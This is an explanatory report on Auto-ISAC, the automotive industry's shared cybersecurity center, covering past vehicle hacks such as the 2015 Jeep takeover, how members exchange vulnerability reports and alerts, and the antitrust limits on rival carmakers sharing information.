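# Auto-ISAC: how rival carmakers share cybersecurity information, and what it suggests for AI safety incidents

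## Why carmakers set up a shared security center

The Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Auto-ISAC) is a member-run non-profit through which companies that make vehicles tell each other about security weaknesses in those vehicles and attacks on them. Fourteen competing automakers founded it in the United States in August 2015. Companies in other sectors, from airlines to water utilities, share security information through their own information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). In this report, an automaker is a company that sells finished vehicles. A supplier sells parts or software to automakers, often supplying the same product to several of them.

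### How cars became hackable

A modern car contains a network of small computers, called electronic control units, that run functions such as the engine, brakes and air-conditioning. A car can have as many as 200 of them, according to CIO's *Feds say only Chryslers were vulnerable to hacks via radio*, and the head unit (the dashboard radio and screen) commonly connects to several. When cars had no link to the outside, sending false commands over that network required physical access to the car. Each wireless feature gives outside signals a way to reach a computer inside the car. Lieu (2015), in *Auto ISAC*, lists remote tire-pressure monitoring, navigation, keyless entry and remote data services among these features. In 2014, industry officials expected more than 60 percent of new vehicles to have an internet connection by 2017, according to Dark Reading's *Automobile Industry Accelerates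 Into Security* (2014).

Researchers showed in stages how attackers could hack cars. In 2011 academics at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, broke into car systems through Bluetooth and doctored CDs. Two years later the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of the steering, brakes and acceleration of a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape, but they assumed an attacker already had access to the car's internal network. In July 2015 they took over a Jeep Cherokee from miles away without needing that access first.

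*Wired* magazine published the story on 21 July 2015. The two men had affected the Jeep's brakes, steering, throttle and ignition, according to *ODI Resume* (2016) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. They got in over the cellular network, through a communications port left open by mistake on the car's Uconnect head unit, made by the supplier Harman International, and from there they could reach the control units. According to *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability*, an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, an intruder could enter Uconnect without authentication, and the unit had direct access to the vehicle's controls.

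The researchers had given their findings in advance to Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's maker, and the company was offering a patch that owners could download or get from a dealer, according to eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears*. After the article appeared, the cellular provider, Sprint, closed the port remotely on 22 July, and Fiat Chrysler filed a safety recall on 23 July, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015). Matthews's *Jeep Hack* (2015), citing *USA Today*, attributed the recall to government pressure.

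The commonly cited figure of 1.4 million recalled vehicles is accurate. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) gives the recall population as 1,416,709. In August 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled another 7,810 Jeep Renegades under a second recall, for a total of 1,424,519. Sprint took about a day to block the long-range route into these cars. The software repair took longer. By July 2016 Fiat Chrysler had repaired 1,134,759 vehicles under the first recall, or 80 percent.

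### Vulnerability, threat, indicator, incident

People in the industry use these four words loosely, and the Jeep case helps to separate them.

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product or system that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has found it. The open port on the Jeep's radio was a vulnerability.

A threat is a person, group or technique that could exploit a vulnerability. A car thief who had learned Miller and Valasek's method would be a threat to Jeep owners, and so is the method itself. Jon Allen of Booz Allen Hamilton, the consulting firm that helped to set up Auto-ISAC, did not separate threats from vulnerabilities. He said in Dark Reading's *Automobile Industry Gears Up For Cyber-Threat Intel-Sharing* (2015) that the threat data members would exchange could be a nation-state or "a code vulnerability". The distinction matters because an automaker can repair its own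 vulnerability but can usually only watch for a hostile state and prepare.

A cyber threat indicator is a technical sign of an attack or a weakness, such as the signature of a piece of malware. To invent an example for the Jeep: a burst of attempts from one source to connect to that port, on thousands of cars, would have been an indicator. (The term also has a legal definition, in the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.)

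An incident is an event in which a system was actually compromised or misused. The Jeep is a hard case because Miller and Valasek took over a real car, but did so to demonstrate a vulnerability. An incident in the ordinary sense would have affected owners. NHTSA reviewed 30 complaints and field reports that alleged thefts or odd behavior due to hacking, including three engine stalls and one sudden unintended acceleration. The acceleration would have been an incident if hacking had been confirmed as the cause. NHTSA confirmed hacking in none of the 30 cases, and 26 of the reports had arrived after the *Wired* article, which suggests that publicity produced most of them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns* quoted a company statement insisting that no unauthorized remote hack of its vehicles had ever happened in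 the real world.

### One supplier's part in several brands

Information about a vulnerability in a Jeep is useful to BMW only if BMW's cars might share it. In 2015 it was unclear whether different carmakers' cars would have the same vulnerabilities. Dark Reading pointed out that a vulnerability may affect only one make, model and year. Robert Strassburger of the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, one of the two trade associations behind Auto-ISAC, acknowledged that every automaker had its own electronic architecture, but he expected more common ground as cars became more connected. The stronger reason to expect overlap was that most automakers buy from many of the same suppliers.

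A case from 2017 shows the overlap. Three researchers at the security company McAfee found two vulnerabilities in a cellular chipset used in telematics units (the modules that connect a car to a mobile network) built by the German supplier Continental. ICS-CERT's *Continental AG Infineon S-Gold 2 (PMB 8876)* (2017) lists the cars that carried the part: several BMW models from 2009 and 2010, some Ford plug-in hybrids, the Nissan Leaf from 2011 to 2015, and many Infiniti models. One vulnerability could let a remote attacker run code on the unit's radio processor. The automakers stated that neither directly affected critical safety features. Continental had no mitigation plan when the advisory came out, and its customers responded differently. Nissan and Infiniti offered to deactivate the units for free, BMW prepared a service measure, and Ford already had a program to update or disable its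 old modems.

Repairs can also get stuck between supplier and automaker. In May 2024, PCA Cyber Security told OpenSynergy, a software supplier, about four vulnerabilities in its Bluetooth software, which Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen, Skoda and a fourth automaker used. OpenSynergy (2025) said it sent patches to its customers that September, but some automakers still had not received them in June 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers identify critical vulnerabilities in automotive Bluetooth systems*. Auto-ISAC had by then been running for more than nine years, so having a shared center does not ensure that a supplier's repair reaches automakers.

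Cars that share a supplier don't always share a flaw, as the Jeep case shows. NHTSA estimated that Harman had sold infotainment systems of some kind for about 2.8 million vehicles (Consumerist, *Regulators Investigating Harman Kardon After Remote Hack Of Jeep*, 2015), and it investigated whether other brands had the same problem as the Jeep. Five months later it concluded that they did not. *Jeep Hacking Defect Found Not to Affect Volkswagen and Audi* (Hackett, 2016) reported that the Audi and Bentley units had several layers of security and separated communication domains, and that they interacted differently with the rest of the car. Even within Fiat Chrysler, other Uconnect radios were unaffected because they had no built-in cellular or short-range wireless link. A shared supplier is therefore a good reason for an automaker to check its own cars, and the check goes much faster if a rival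 has explained what to look for.

### The model from 1998

The automakers modeled their center on a government policy that was then 17 years old. In May 1998 the Clinton Administration (1998) published a white paper on Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), its policy for protecting "critical infrastructures" such as telecommunications, energy, banking, transport and water. These systems had once been largely separate, but automation had linked them, so an attack on one could now spread to others. The administration preferred to rely on the market and voluntary cooperation, and to regulate only if there was a material failure of the market.

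Under the directive, federal officials were to "strongly encourage" the owners and operators of infrastructure to create an information sharing and analysis center. The private sector would decide its design. The center could gather reports from companies, analyze them, remove details unfit to pass on, and distribute the result to industry and to a new warning center at the FBI. It could also pass information from the government to companies. Companies could still deal with the government directly.

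The administration named the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, as a possible model. It envisioned a body with deep technical expertise, baseline statistics and a library of past cases, but no regulatory or law enforcement mission. A company risks less by admitting a weakness to a body that cannot fine or prosecute it. The administration foresaw that this alone might not reassure company lawyers, so it ordered studies of the liability companies might incur by taking part, existing legal obstacles to sharing, and better protection for trade secrets.

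The white paper described a single center, but the government worked with each industry to set up its own, as Lieu recounts. New ones kept appearing, often after trouble. Retailers formed theirs after attacks on chains such as Target and Home Depot. Auto-ISAC joined the National Council of ISACs (2016), which coordinates these centers, bringing its membership to 23. The older transport ISACs had covered roads, bridges, rail and mass transit, but none concentrated on the vehicles using the roads.

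### From the 2014 letter to the 2016 platform

That gap had already caused difficulty in 2010, when researchers from San Diego and Washington briefed NHTSA on their work on car security. Lieu explains that to tell the industry as well, they would have had to find the right people at each automaker and ask for a meeting, and an automaker whose cars were not directly affected might not have been interested. This experience and the growing connectivity of cars led NHTSA to encourage the industry to consider an ISAC.

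In July 2014 the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers and the Association of Global Automakers jointly wrote to NHTSA that the industry intended to pursue a shared security center. The Alliance had twelve members, including Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler; the Association included Honda, Nissan and Subaru. Over the following year the industry worked through what the center would need, including a board, membership criteria and fees, rules for submitting and distributing reports, a technical platform, legal documents and a budget. The planners also listed "culture", by which they meant an environment in which competitors would trust each other enough to share information.

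The associations announced on 14 July 2015 that the center would open later that year. The organizers planned to admit suppliers at a later stage. The center was incorporated in August 2015. Auto-ISAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* says there were 14 founding automakers, while some early reports, such as JD Supra's, say 12 because they cover only the Alliance. The sharing platform went live in January 2016, according to the ISAO Standards Organization, and suppliers could join from that year.

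The announcement came a week before *Wired* published the Jeep story, and the letter to NHTSA came a year before the story. The Jeep demonstration did not cause the industry to set up Auto-ISAC. Earlier demonstrations, with the regulator's encouragement, are a better explanation. Fiat Chrysler, a member of the Alliance, had seen the researchers' findings before publication, but the plan was already a year old by July 2015, when Miller told Dark Reading that the center's organizers had never contacted him or Valasek. Allen said at the time that many ISACs form after attacks on their industries, and that the automakers were starting before an attack on theirs.

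Miller doubted that sharing was the real problem. He and Valasek had sent Ford and Toyota their paper on the Escape and the Prius and had received little response. He told Dark Reading in 2014 that they had no trouble publicizing their research but had difficulty "getting manufacturers to make changes based on it". This is a fair objection to the model. A center on the 1998 pattern can deliver a warning to the right engineer at every automaker, which would have spared the researchers of 2010 much effort, but it cannot make anyone act. In the Jeep case, the formal pressure came from NHTSA, to which automakers must report safety defects.

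### Why the exchange raises antitrust questions

Antitrust law exists to keep companies competing, and rivals can stop competing without signing an agreement. If two automakers know each other's prices, costs, output or product plans, each can predict what the other will do and compete less hard, so buyers pay more or get less. Lawyers call such facts competitively sensitive information. A vulnerability report need not contain any, but it easily could. A list of affected models may show which supplier an automaker uses and how many units it buys, and a repair schedule may reveal the date of a new model. US courts generally judge such exchanges by weighing the likely harm to competition against the benefits, so a security purpose helps but does not guarantee that an exchange is legal. The Alliance wanted more legal certainty, and when it announced the center in July 2015 it also asked the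 government for "legal protections that facilitate cyber security information sharing", as Vanian (2015) reported in *Automakers unite to prevent cars from being hacked*.

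## What members share and how a report reaches the others

Auto-ISAC asks for threat intelligence, potential vulnerabilities, incident reports with lessons learned, and advice on mitigation (ways to remove a weakness or limit the harm), according to the slides for a public meeting, Auto-ISAC's *Monthly Virtual Community Call* (2023). How much a report reveals about its sender depends on its subject. A list of criminal groups that attack car companies could come from anyone, but a report on a weakness in one radio, with the part number, could come from only a few companies.

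### Four kinds of information

Threat intelligence describes attackers and their methods, in general or specific terms. The same slides list eight ransomware groups that were then targeting the industry, and describe attackers who tried stolen passwords on automotive customers' accounts. Indicators are more specific, such as an internet address that an attacker is using, which a company can block at once. Attackers can easily change addresses, so an indicator may be worthless within days, while a description of their method stays useful for longer. Sharing either kind reveals little about the sender except that it has been attacked, as most large companies have.

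To use a vulnerability report, recipients need to know the component, the software version and how an attacker could get in. The report stays useful for a long time because cars stay on the road for many years and repairs are slow. A year after the Jeep recall, a fifth of the cars still lacked the software repair. Rivals can also learn more about the sender from a vulnerability report than from any other kind, including which supplier the company uses, what software it runs, and that some of its cars are currently open to attack.

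The addresses an attacker used soon go out of date, but an account of how the intruder got in, who noticed and what the company did next can teach others for years. Sending such an account is awkward because the company has to admit that its defenses failed and may hint at what it lost. Members go through some of this material in closed meetings. In 2023 the agenda of the group for security chiefs included a chronological review of an incident, according to Auto-ISAC's *2023 Annual Report* (2023).

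Mitigations vary the most in how much they reveal. An instruction to close a particular port is as specific as a vulnerability report, and a competent engineer can work out the weakness from it. General good practice, such as how to train staff or vet suppliers, reveals almost nothing and goes out of date slowly. Auto-ISAC kept its first set of guides for about eight years before replacing them.

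Much of the information members exchange is unrelated to hacking cars. In 2018 the center dealt only with vehicle security, though Auto-ISAC (2018) expected to add factories and office networks, and it has since done so. Its forecast for 2024 covered ransomware attacks on automakers' and suppliers' business networks, as well as electronic car theft and attacks on charging systems. A company can pass on a ransomware warning without mentioning its products, so these warnings are probably the easiest material to share with a rival.

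### From submission to alert

A member submits a report through a secure online portal and chooses what to put in it. Auto-ISAC removes the sender's name unless the member has agreed to be identified. Auto-ISAC says its Intelligence Coordinator handles any questions about the report directly with the member. Anonymity makes it easier to send a report but harder for members to see who is contributing.

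The center's analysts then check the report and add context. They also draw on material from government agencies, academics, vendors and public sources. The alert they write usually covers the threat or vulnerability, its severity and impact, and a suggested mitigation. The intelligence team had six people in 2022, four of them analysts, according to *Auto-ISAC Overview* by Josh Davis, a Toyota security chief who then chaired the board. The center had 78 members at the time, 29 of them automakers. A team of six probably can't test a flaw on all those automakers' cars, so each member still has to find out whether its own vehicles are affected.

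Members exchange reports and questions on the Reporting Exchange and Discussion platform (RED), which is closed to outsiders. They send indicators through a separate system, the Threat Indicator Report Exchange (TIRE), according to Auto-ISAC (2024). The software company Cyware announced that its products would let members collect and share threat intelligence automatically, according to Security MEA's *Cyware enhances automated threat intelligence sharing with Auto-ISAC*. Automation suits indicators because a computer can block an address before anyone has read a report about it, but a vulnerability report still needs an engineer.

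Members can also post a request for information on RED to ask the others about an event or a practice. Asking carries some risk too. If an automaker asks under its own name whether anyone has seen odd traffic from a certain supplier's modem, readers can infer that it uses the modem and is worried about it.

Auto-ISAC also sends two bulletins. The daily one, DRIVEN (Daily Research, Incident, Vulnerability and Executive News), draws on public sources, and non-members can subscribe. The weekly Cyber and Automotive Report adds highlights from the members-only material.

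Members share the rest in conversation. Auto-ISAC had 14 working groups in 2023. One deals with vehicles and other products, and another with office networks and factory systems. In a third, chief information security officers meet monthly to discuss attacks on their own companies. Executives from 31 companies took part in 2023, and at a roundtable several companies described their experience of ransomware. Anonymity is hard to keep in a meeting, where people generally know who is speaking and who employs them, but members can ask follow-up questions on the spot.

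Government agencies and the police can see a member's submission only if that member approves. Even then, Auto-ISAC removes identifying details and shares the submission only with agencies that need it. The road safety regulator NHTSA therefore has to ask companies for information itself. In *Auto-ISAC Cybersecurity Summit Keynote*, NHTSA's chief counsel, Simshauser, invited members to report newly discovered vulnerabilities to the regulator as well as to each other.

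### How far a recipient may pass a report on

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that say how far a recipient may pass information on. Many security organizations use it. Davis's slides include a chart of the four labels:

- Red information stays with the people in the meeting or conversation where they heard it.
- Amber information may go to others in the recipient's organization, and to clients or customers who need it to protect themselves.
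- Green information may go to peers and partner organizations in the same sector, but not onto public channels.
- White information may go to anyone. Version 2.0 of the protocol calls this label "clear".

A security chief who hears about a flaw under a red label cannot tell the engineers who would have to repair it, yet nervous senders will be tempted to choose red. Amber is more practical for an unrepaired vulnerability, though it fits the car industry imperfectly. A supplier has only a handful of automakers as customers, but an automaker has millions of drivers, and warning all of them would make the flaw public. Members therefore have to judge which customers "need to know".

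The labels are instructions, so they work only if people apply them consistently. The slides for the October 2023 meeting carry the "clear" label and, on the same pages, the words "Sensitive and Confidential". The meeting was labeled green and "off the record", although anyone could attend and Auto-ISAC recorded it. Several slides from a speaker at CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, were marked amber, including one about additions to a catalog that CISA publishes. These contradictions did no obvious harm because the material was largely public already, but if it had been secret, the recipients would not have known which rule to follow.

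The labels also place no limit on what a company does with the information internally. Auto-ISAC's antitrust rules have to deal with that.

### Who governs and who gets access

Automakers founded the center and still hold most of its board seats, but suppliers now have a larger share. In 2022 the board had 24 seats, 20 for automakers and four for others. Davis said a board of that size had trouble reaching its quorum of half the directors and then getting a majority for a decision. The board has had ten seats since January 2023. Automakers must hold more than half of them and other members at least 30 percent.

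In the first year, six board seats went to vehicle makers (Toyota, General Motors, Honda, Ford, Volkswagen and Polaris) and four to suppliers, including Bosch and Aptiv. This raised the suppliers' share from 17 to 40 percent, but vehicle makers held all four offices (chair, vice chair, secretary and treasurer). The board sets strategy, and an executive director runs the daily work. A committee of members reviews what intelligence members need and recommends changes to the alerts and bulletins.

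To be a member of Auto-ISAC, a company must make vehicles, supply parts or services for them, or depend on them for deliveries, and no government may control it. A member's affiliate can apply for associate membership. Security vendors, trade associations, researchers, government agencies, training companies, banks and investors can't be members, but Auto-ISAC directs them to its partnership programs.

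| Group | Who belongs to it | What they can get | What they can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Automakers, suppliers, fleets and carriers | Alerts, the members-only platform, working groups, early copies of the guides | Reports, indicators, questions, drafts of the guides |
| Partners | Security vendors, associations, universities, agencies | Sessions with members; for community partners, a green version of the yearly threat assessment on request | Research, training, anonymized information |
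| Everyone else | Anyone interested | The daily bulletin, the monthly call, published guides and reports | Findings submitted through the website |

Auto-ISAC's boundaries are not always clear. It excludes security vendors, presumably because a vendor could use a member's weakness to sell its services. Yet Bosch, a member with a seat on the board, also sells cybersecurity services and presented them to other members at an Auto-ISAC event in 2023. In 2022 Davis wanted the center to clarify whether companies without a product on the market could join. *Garmin and PlusAI Join the Auto-ISAC Membership* (Shokouhi, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the center admitted PlusAI, which was still testing its driverless truck software and planned to launch it commercially in 2027. Davis also thought it was unclear which sector's center should lead on threats to charging networks, which connect cars to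 the power grid.

### An invented example: a flaw in a telematics unit

Suppose a supplier finds a flaw in a telematics unit that it sells to automakers A, B and C. A specially written text message can make the unit's modem run an attacker's code. The modem chip comes from another company, which also sells it to competing makers of telematics units. Automaker D buys its units from one of those competitors.

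The supplier can reach its customers A, B and C directly, but it needs Auto-ISAC to reach D because it does not know that D's cars contain the same chip.

1. The supplier confirms the flaw and privately tells the chipmaker and its three customers. Each automaker learns the part number, the affected software and the plan for a repair. The supplier does not tell A that B and C have the same problem, though A may guess.
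2. It then submits a report to Auto-ISAC. It describes the chip and the attack, and leaves out the unit's part number and the names of its customers. The Intelligence Coordinator calls with a question, so the center's staff now know both the flaw and the sender.
3. An analyst checks the technical account, makes sure that it does not name the supplier and rates the flaw as severe. The analyst also suggests a temporary measure, which is to ask mobile carriers to filter the dangerous messages. Auto-ISAC posts the alert on RED under an amber label.
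4. Every member can now read that this chip has a serious flaw. D's engineers ask their own supplier whether it uses the chip, and learn that it does. D then posts an anonymous request asking whether the filter has worked for anyone.
5. The chipmaker corrects its software and both suppliers adapt it for their units. A updates its cars over the air within weeks, while B has to bring its cars into dealerships and C is still testing. D receives the repair through its own supplier. The other members learn that a repair exists, but not how many of their rivals' cars still lack it.
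6. Once the repair is available everywhere, the supplier publishes an advisory under its own name and sends Auto-ISAC an account of what it learned. The public now knows who found the flaw, because the supplier has chosen to say so.

Before that last step, the supplier's identity could leak in several ways even though the alert does not name it. A, B and C will recognize the alert because they have already had a private notice about the same flaw. An engineer from the supplier might answer questions about the chip too readily in a working group. D might forward the alert to its own supplier, which competes directly with the sender and may know which few companies use this chip. Three automakers updating their telematics units in the same month would be another clue.

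The identifying details hardest to keep out are those in the alert's own contents. If the supplier had included the unit's part number, engineers across the industry could have identified the maker. Omitting it protects the supplier but makes the alert less useful to an automaker that does not know which chips are in the units it buys. Anonymity is also weak in a small market. If only three companies make units with this chip, an outsider guessing at random has a one-in-three chance of naming the supplier, and a competitor among the three has a one-in-two chance because it can rule itself out.

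Auto-ISAC accepts findings from anyone, including independent researchers, but says it is not a coordinated disclosure organization. Such an organization brings the finder of a flaw together with the affected manufacturers to agree on a repair and a publication date. In the example, Auto-ISAC never manages the repair, so the supplier has to do this work itself.

The McAfee researchers who found the real flaws in Continental's telematics units in 2017 presented them publicly at DEF CON, a hacker conference, according to SecurityWeek's *TCU Flaws Expose Cars to Remote Hacking*, and the government advisory named both Continental and the affected car brands. An exchange like Auto-ISAC's can keep a supplier anonymous only while few people know about the flaw.

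### Shared products that disclose no flaw

Alerts are useful because they are specific, which is also why companies hesitate to send them. Members have also jointly written reference works that do not require any company to admit to a particular weakness.

One of them is the Automotive Threat Matrix, a catalog of ways attackers break into vehicles. Auto-ISAC (2024) launched it in March 2024 and modeled it on ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of computer attacks from the US research organization MITRE. When Mackay (2021), of General Motors, presented an early version of the matrix, ATT&CK had sections for office networks, mobile devices and industrial control systems, but none for cars. Each column of the matrix is a tactic, meaning something an attacker wants to achieve, and lists techniques for achieving it. Mackay's version takes many of its columns from ATT&CK, including initial access, persistence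 (staying in the system) and lateral movement (getting from one computer to the next). Other columns, such as "affect vehicle function", suit vehicles in particular.

The Jeep attack fits these columns well. The open port gave initial access, moving from the radio to the control units was lateral movement, and interfering with the brakes affected vehicle function.

Auto-ISAC builds the matrix from validated attacks and reproducible, peer-reviewed research, according to its *Automotive Threat Matrix*. Members can therefore contribute without revealing secrets, but the matrix will lack techniques known only to one automaker or only to criminals. Engineers can use it to look for likely ways into a new design or to plan security tests, and companies can use it when they report to regulators under UN Regulation 155, a rule on vehicle cybersecurity. The matrix should also help with anonymous reports.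 An analyst can write that an attacker moved laterally from a telematics unit without saying whose unit it was, and can count how often a technique appears across reports without identifying the senders.

The best practice guides are more general still. Auto-ISAC issued seven in 2016 and 2017, at first only to members. Members spent two years revising them, and Auto-ISAC (2025) released five new ones in April 2025, which anyone can download:

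- *Cybersecurity Management and Operations* includes the handling of vulnerabilities in vehicles, infrastructure and supply chains.
- *Cybersecurity Awareness and Training* is about teaching employees to recognize risks.
- *Cybersecurity Governance, Risk, and Compliance* deals with oversight inside the company and with meeting regulations.
- *Third-party Cybersecurity Risk Management* addresses the risks that come with relying on many suppliers.
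- *Secure Development Lifecycle* explains how to build security into software from the first design to release.

Companies choose which practices to adopt. Auto-ISAC's *Our Living, Function-Based Approaches Help Manage Vehicle Cyber Risk* describes them as "not required" and "aspirational", so an automaker can ignore every guide without breaking a rule. The guides can help a company set up a team that handles vulnerability reports well, but they don't contain current information about flaws in specific parts, such as a particular modem.

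A report from February 2025 comes closer to that problem. It covers the software bill of materials, a structured list of the libraries and other components in a piece of software. Fifty-four automakers and suppliers worked on the report, according to Shokouhi's announcement. If automaker D in the invented example had held such a list for its telematics units, including the modem's software, its engineers could have searched it for the flawed component instead of waiting for their supplier to answer.

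## When antitrust law objects to rivals exchanging information

In the invented example of the telematics unit, automaker D learns from an anonymous alert that a modem chip has a serious flaw. Antitrust regulators are unlikely to object to that. If the alert also said that A would launch its next model six months late because of the repair, D could keep its prices high until that model arrived, and buyers would pay more in the meantime. Both facts are secret and come from the same flaw, but only the launch date is competitively sensitive.

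### Confidential, technical and competitively sensitive

Information is competitively sensitive if it could help rivals coordinate instead of compete. The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's April 2014 *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* gives as examples recent, current and future prices, cost data and output levels. The two antitrust agencies worry more about current and future plans than about historical figures, because past prices are a poor guide to future ones.

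Confidential information is not always competitively sensitive. Instructions for breaking into an unrepaired car radio are highly confidential because a thief could use them, but a rival automaker could not use them to predict a price. Public information can be competitively sensitive, as a Norwegian case described in the OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) shows. Three grocery groups let each other's "price hunters" collect shelf prices several times a day, and argued that any shopper could see these prices. The Norwegian competition authority found that a chain had little reason to cut a price if its rivals could match the cut within hours, and it fined the three groups 4.9 billion kroner.

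Sharing technical information can harm competition, depending on what the information is about. Most technical facts about attacks are harmless, but if a carmaker shared the specifications of a car due in three years, a rival could plan around them.

| Information | Confidential? | Technical? | Competitively sensitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internet address that an attacker is using | Rarely for long | Yes | No |
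| How to exploit an unrepaired flaw in a radio | Yes | Yes | Not in itself |
| What an automaker pays for the radio | Yes | No | Yes |
| When a future model will switch to another radio | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| How many cars an automaker had repaired by last year | No, if it was a recall | No | Hardly, because it is old and public |
| How many cars it will repair next month, and at what cost | Yes | Partly | Probably, because it reveals costs and workshop capacity |

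### What section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. They have two ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning automatically illegal. If two automakers fix a price or divide up customers, a court does not ask whether the price was fair or whether anyone was harmed. Lawyers call such an agreement "naked" when it has no connection to a legitimate joint project. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* applies this distinction to rivals who coordinate the prices they pay.

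Courts judge most other agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's likely harm to competition against its benefits. They compare the market under the agreement with what it would be without it. They mainly ask whether the agreement makes companies more able or willing to raise prices, or to reduce output, quality, service or innovation. If it probably does, they must also weigh its benefits.

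An exchange of information usually falls under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case about gypsum board makers, the Supreme Court recognized that even exchanging prices can sometimes make a market more competitive. But companies can violate section 1 without agreeing on a price. According to the OECD, the Department of Justice has argued in recent court filings that an exchange can violate the section by itself and can also be evidence of a price-fixing agreement, which would be illegal per se.

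A cartel lasts only if its members can reach a common understanding, notice when a company departs from it, and punish that company quickly enough to deter others. Economists see a danger in information exchange because good information about rivals makes each of these easier. An automaker that secretly discounts its pickups can win customers for months, but if its rivals see its actual selling prices every week, they will match the discount before it has gained much.

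The scholars Peter Carstensen and Annkathrin Marschall want a stricter rule. They have argued that courts should presume that an agreement between rivals to exchange competitively sensitive information is illegal, according to *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a paper from BIAC, the business group that advises the OECD. Under that rule, a security center would depend even more on showing that its information was not competitively sensitive.

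### Exchanging facts and agreeing what to do

Suppose ten automakers learn at a meeting that a supplier's radio is insecure. If each then decides separately whether to keep buying it, they have only exchanged information. Agreeing to stop buying it would be a boycott of the supplier, which is much riskier legally even if the radio is as insecure as they think.

The Department of Justice made this distinction in 1998, when companies wanted to share ways to repair software that might fail in the year 2000. In a letter to the National Association of Manufacturers, it raised no objection to exchanging repair methods, but said it would be concerned if participants used the program to exchange prices, or agreed not to deal with certain suppliers or not to compete for particular business.

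Agreements on when to publish a flaw are a harder case. Automakers with the same flaw may agree to keep it secret until all of them have a repair, so that criminals cannot attack the slower ones' customers. This is an agreement about conduct, but it restricts only what the companies publish and clearly aims to protect customers, so it would probably survive the rule of reason. An agreement not to repair cars before a certain date, so that no company looks slow, would be much harder to defend because it would suppress competition over how quickly automakers protect their customers.

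A court may infer an agreement from an exchange of information. The OECD describes a Japanese case in which executives of three shutter manufacturers met on 5 March 2008 and discussed their rising costs and the prices they intended to charge. They wrote nothing down, but all three then raised prices by about 10 percent, and in 2023 the Tokyo High Court upheld the finding that they had reached an understanding.

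US agencies have also challenged exchanges without alleging any agreement on prices. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained a consent order over exchanges between Bosley and a competing hair restoration company, according to the National Law Review. The two had told each other about future products, price floors, discounts and plans to expand or contract. The FTC used its separate power to prohibit unfair methods of competition. In September 2023 the Department of Justice sued Agri Stats, which compiled benchmarking reports for poultry and meat processors, and a proposed settlement followed in May 2026. Both cases concerned the ordinary commercial information on which companies compete. A center that shares only information about attacks and flaws should have little of it to pass on.

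### The agencies' reasoning in April 2014

Lawyers had nevertheless been warning companies about sharing security information with competitors. The two agencies responded in their joint statement of 10 April 2014 that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Bill Baer, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called properly designed sharing an "antitrust no-brainer".

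The agencies applied the rule of reason to incident and threat reports, indicators, threat signatures and alerts, which they called cyber threat information. Their conclusion rests on three premises about why companies share this information, what it contains and how sharing it affects competition.

The agencies first considered the purpose of sharing, and wrote that companies "virtually always" share such information to protect networks and deter attacks. This is plainly true of malware signatures, which a company can use for little except looking for the malware. It is less certain to hold for everything people say at a meeting arranged for a good purpose. BIAC notes that executives in the lysine and citric acid cartels used legitimate association meetings as cover for side discussions about prices. In a European case, detergent makers began to coordinate illegally during a genuine sustainability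 initiative. The agencies warned in a footnote that antitrust issues could arise if companies used sharing as a "cover" to fix prices or divide markets.

A protective purpose does not excuse every restriction either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous work. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reads the decision as arguably barring agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. On that reading, automakers could not defend a pact to keep prices up by promising to spend the money on security. Sharing attack data is easier to defend because customers pay for its benefits, such as safer cars and cheaper protection, and companies compete to provide them.

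The second premise is that the information is technical. The agencies compared a threat signature to a digital fingerprint, and noted that a company that knows the source address of an attack can block it. They contrasted this with prices, output and business plans. The distinction is clear for indicators, which computers can exchange without anyone discussing business. It is less clear for vulnerability reports, which can reveal an automaker's suppliers or the date of a new model. Advice on mitigation can be even more commercial, because "replace this radio with that one" is also a recommendation to buy from a particular supplier. The law firm Wiley Rein warned clients in *FTC and DOJ Release Guidance on Antitrust Implications of Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2014) that they still had to be careful about preferred vendors, business plans and innovations.

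The agencies' remaining premise is that sharing the information is unlikely to raise prices or to reduce output, quality, service or innovation. This is convincing for prices and output. It is hard to see how knowing which IP address is attacking Toyota would let Ford charge more for a truck.

The effect on competition over quality is less certain, because security is part of a car's quality. If automakers told each other how long they take to repair serious flaws, and none took less than six months, a company that had planned to spend heavily on doing it in two might decide there was no hurry. The slowest company, though, might be embarrassed into improving. The agencies wrote that harm appeared unlikely "in the abstract" but that the analysis was "intensely fact-driven". By then the Justice Department had reviewed only one cybersecurity exchange.

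### The letters to EPRI and CyberPoint

That exchange belonged to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that does research for the energy industry. EPRI had asked for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Companies can request one before they start, and the FTC issues similar advisory opinions.

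EPRI wanted energy companies to exchange best practices and information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities. It expected that they might later discuss attacks in real time, with information from governments, other industries and outside experts. In its letter of 2 October 2000 the Justice Department said it had no intention of challenging the program. Its reasoning relied on limits that EPRI had proposed:

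- All the information would relate directly to physical security or cybersecurity.
- Participants would not discuss the prices of equipment.
- They would not recommend particular vendors.
- They would not discuss purchasing or future product innovation.

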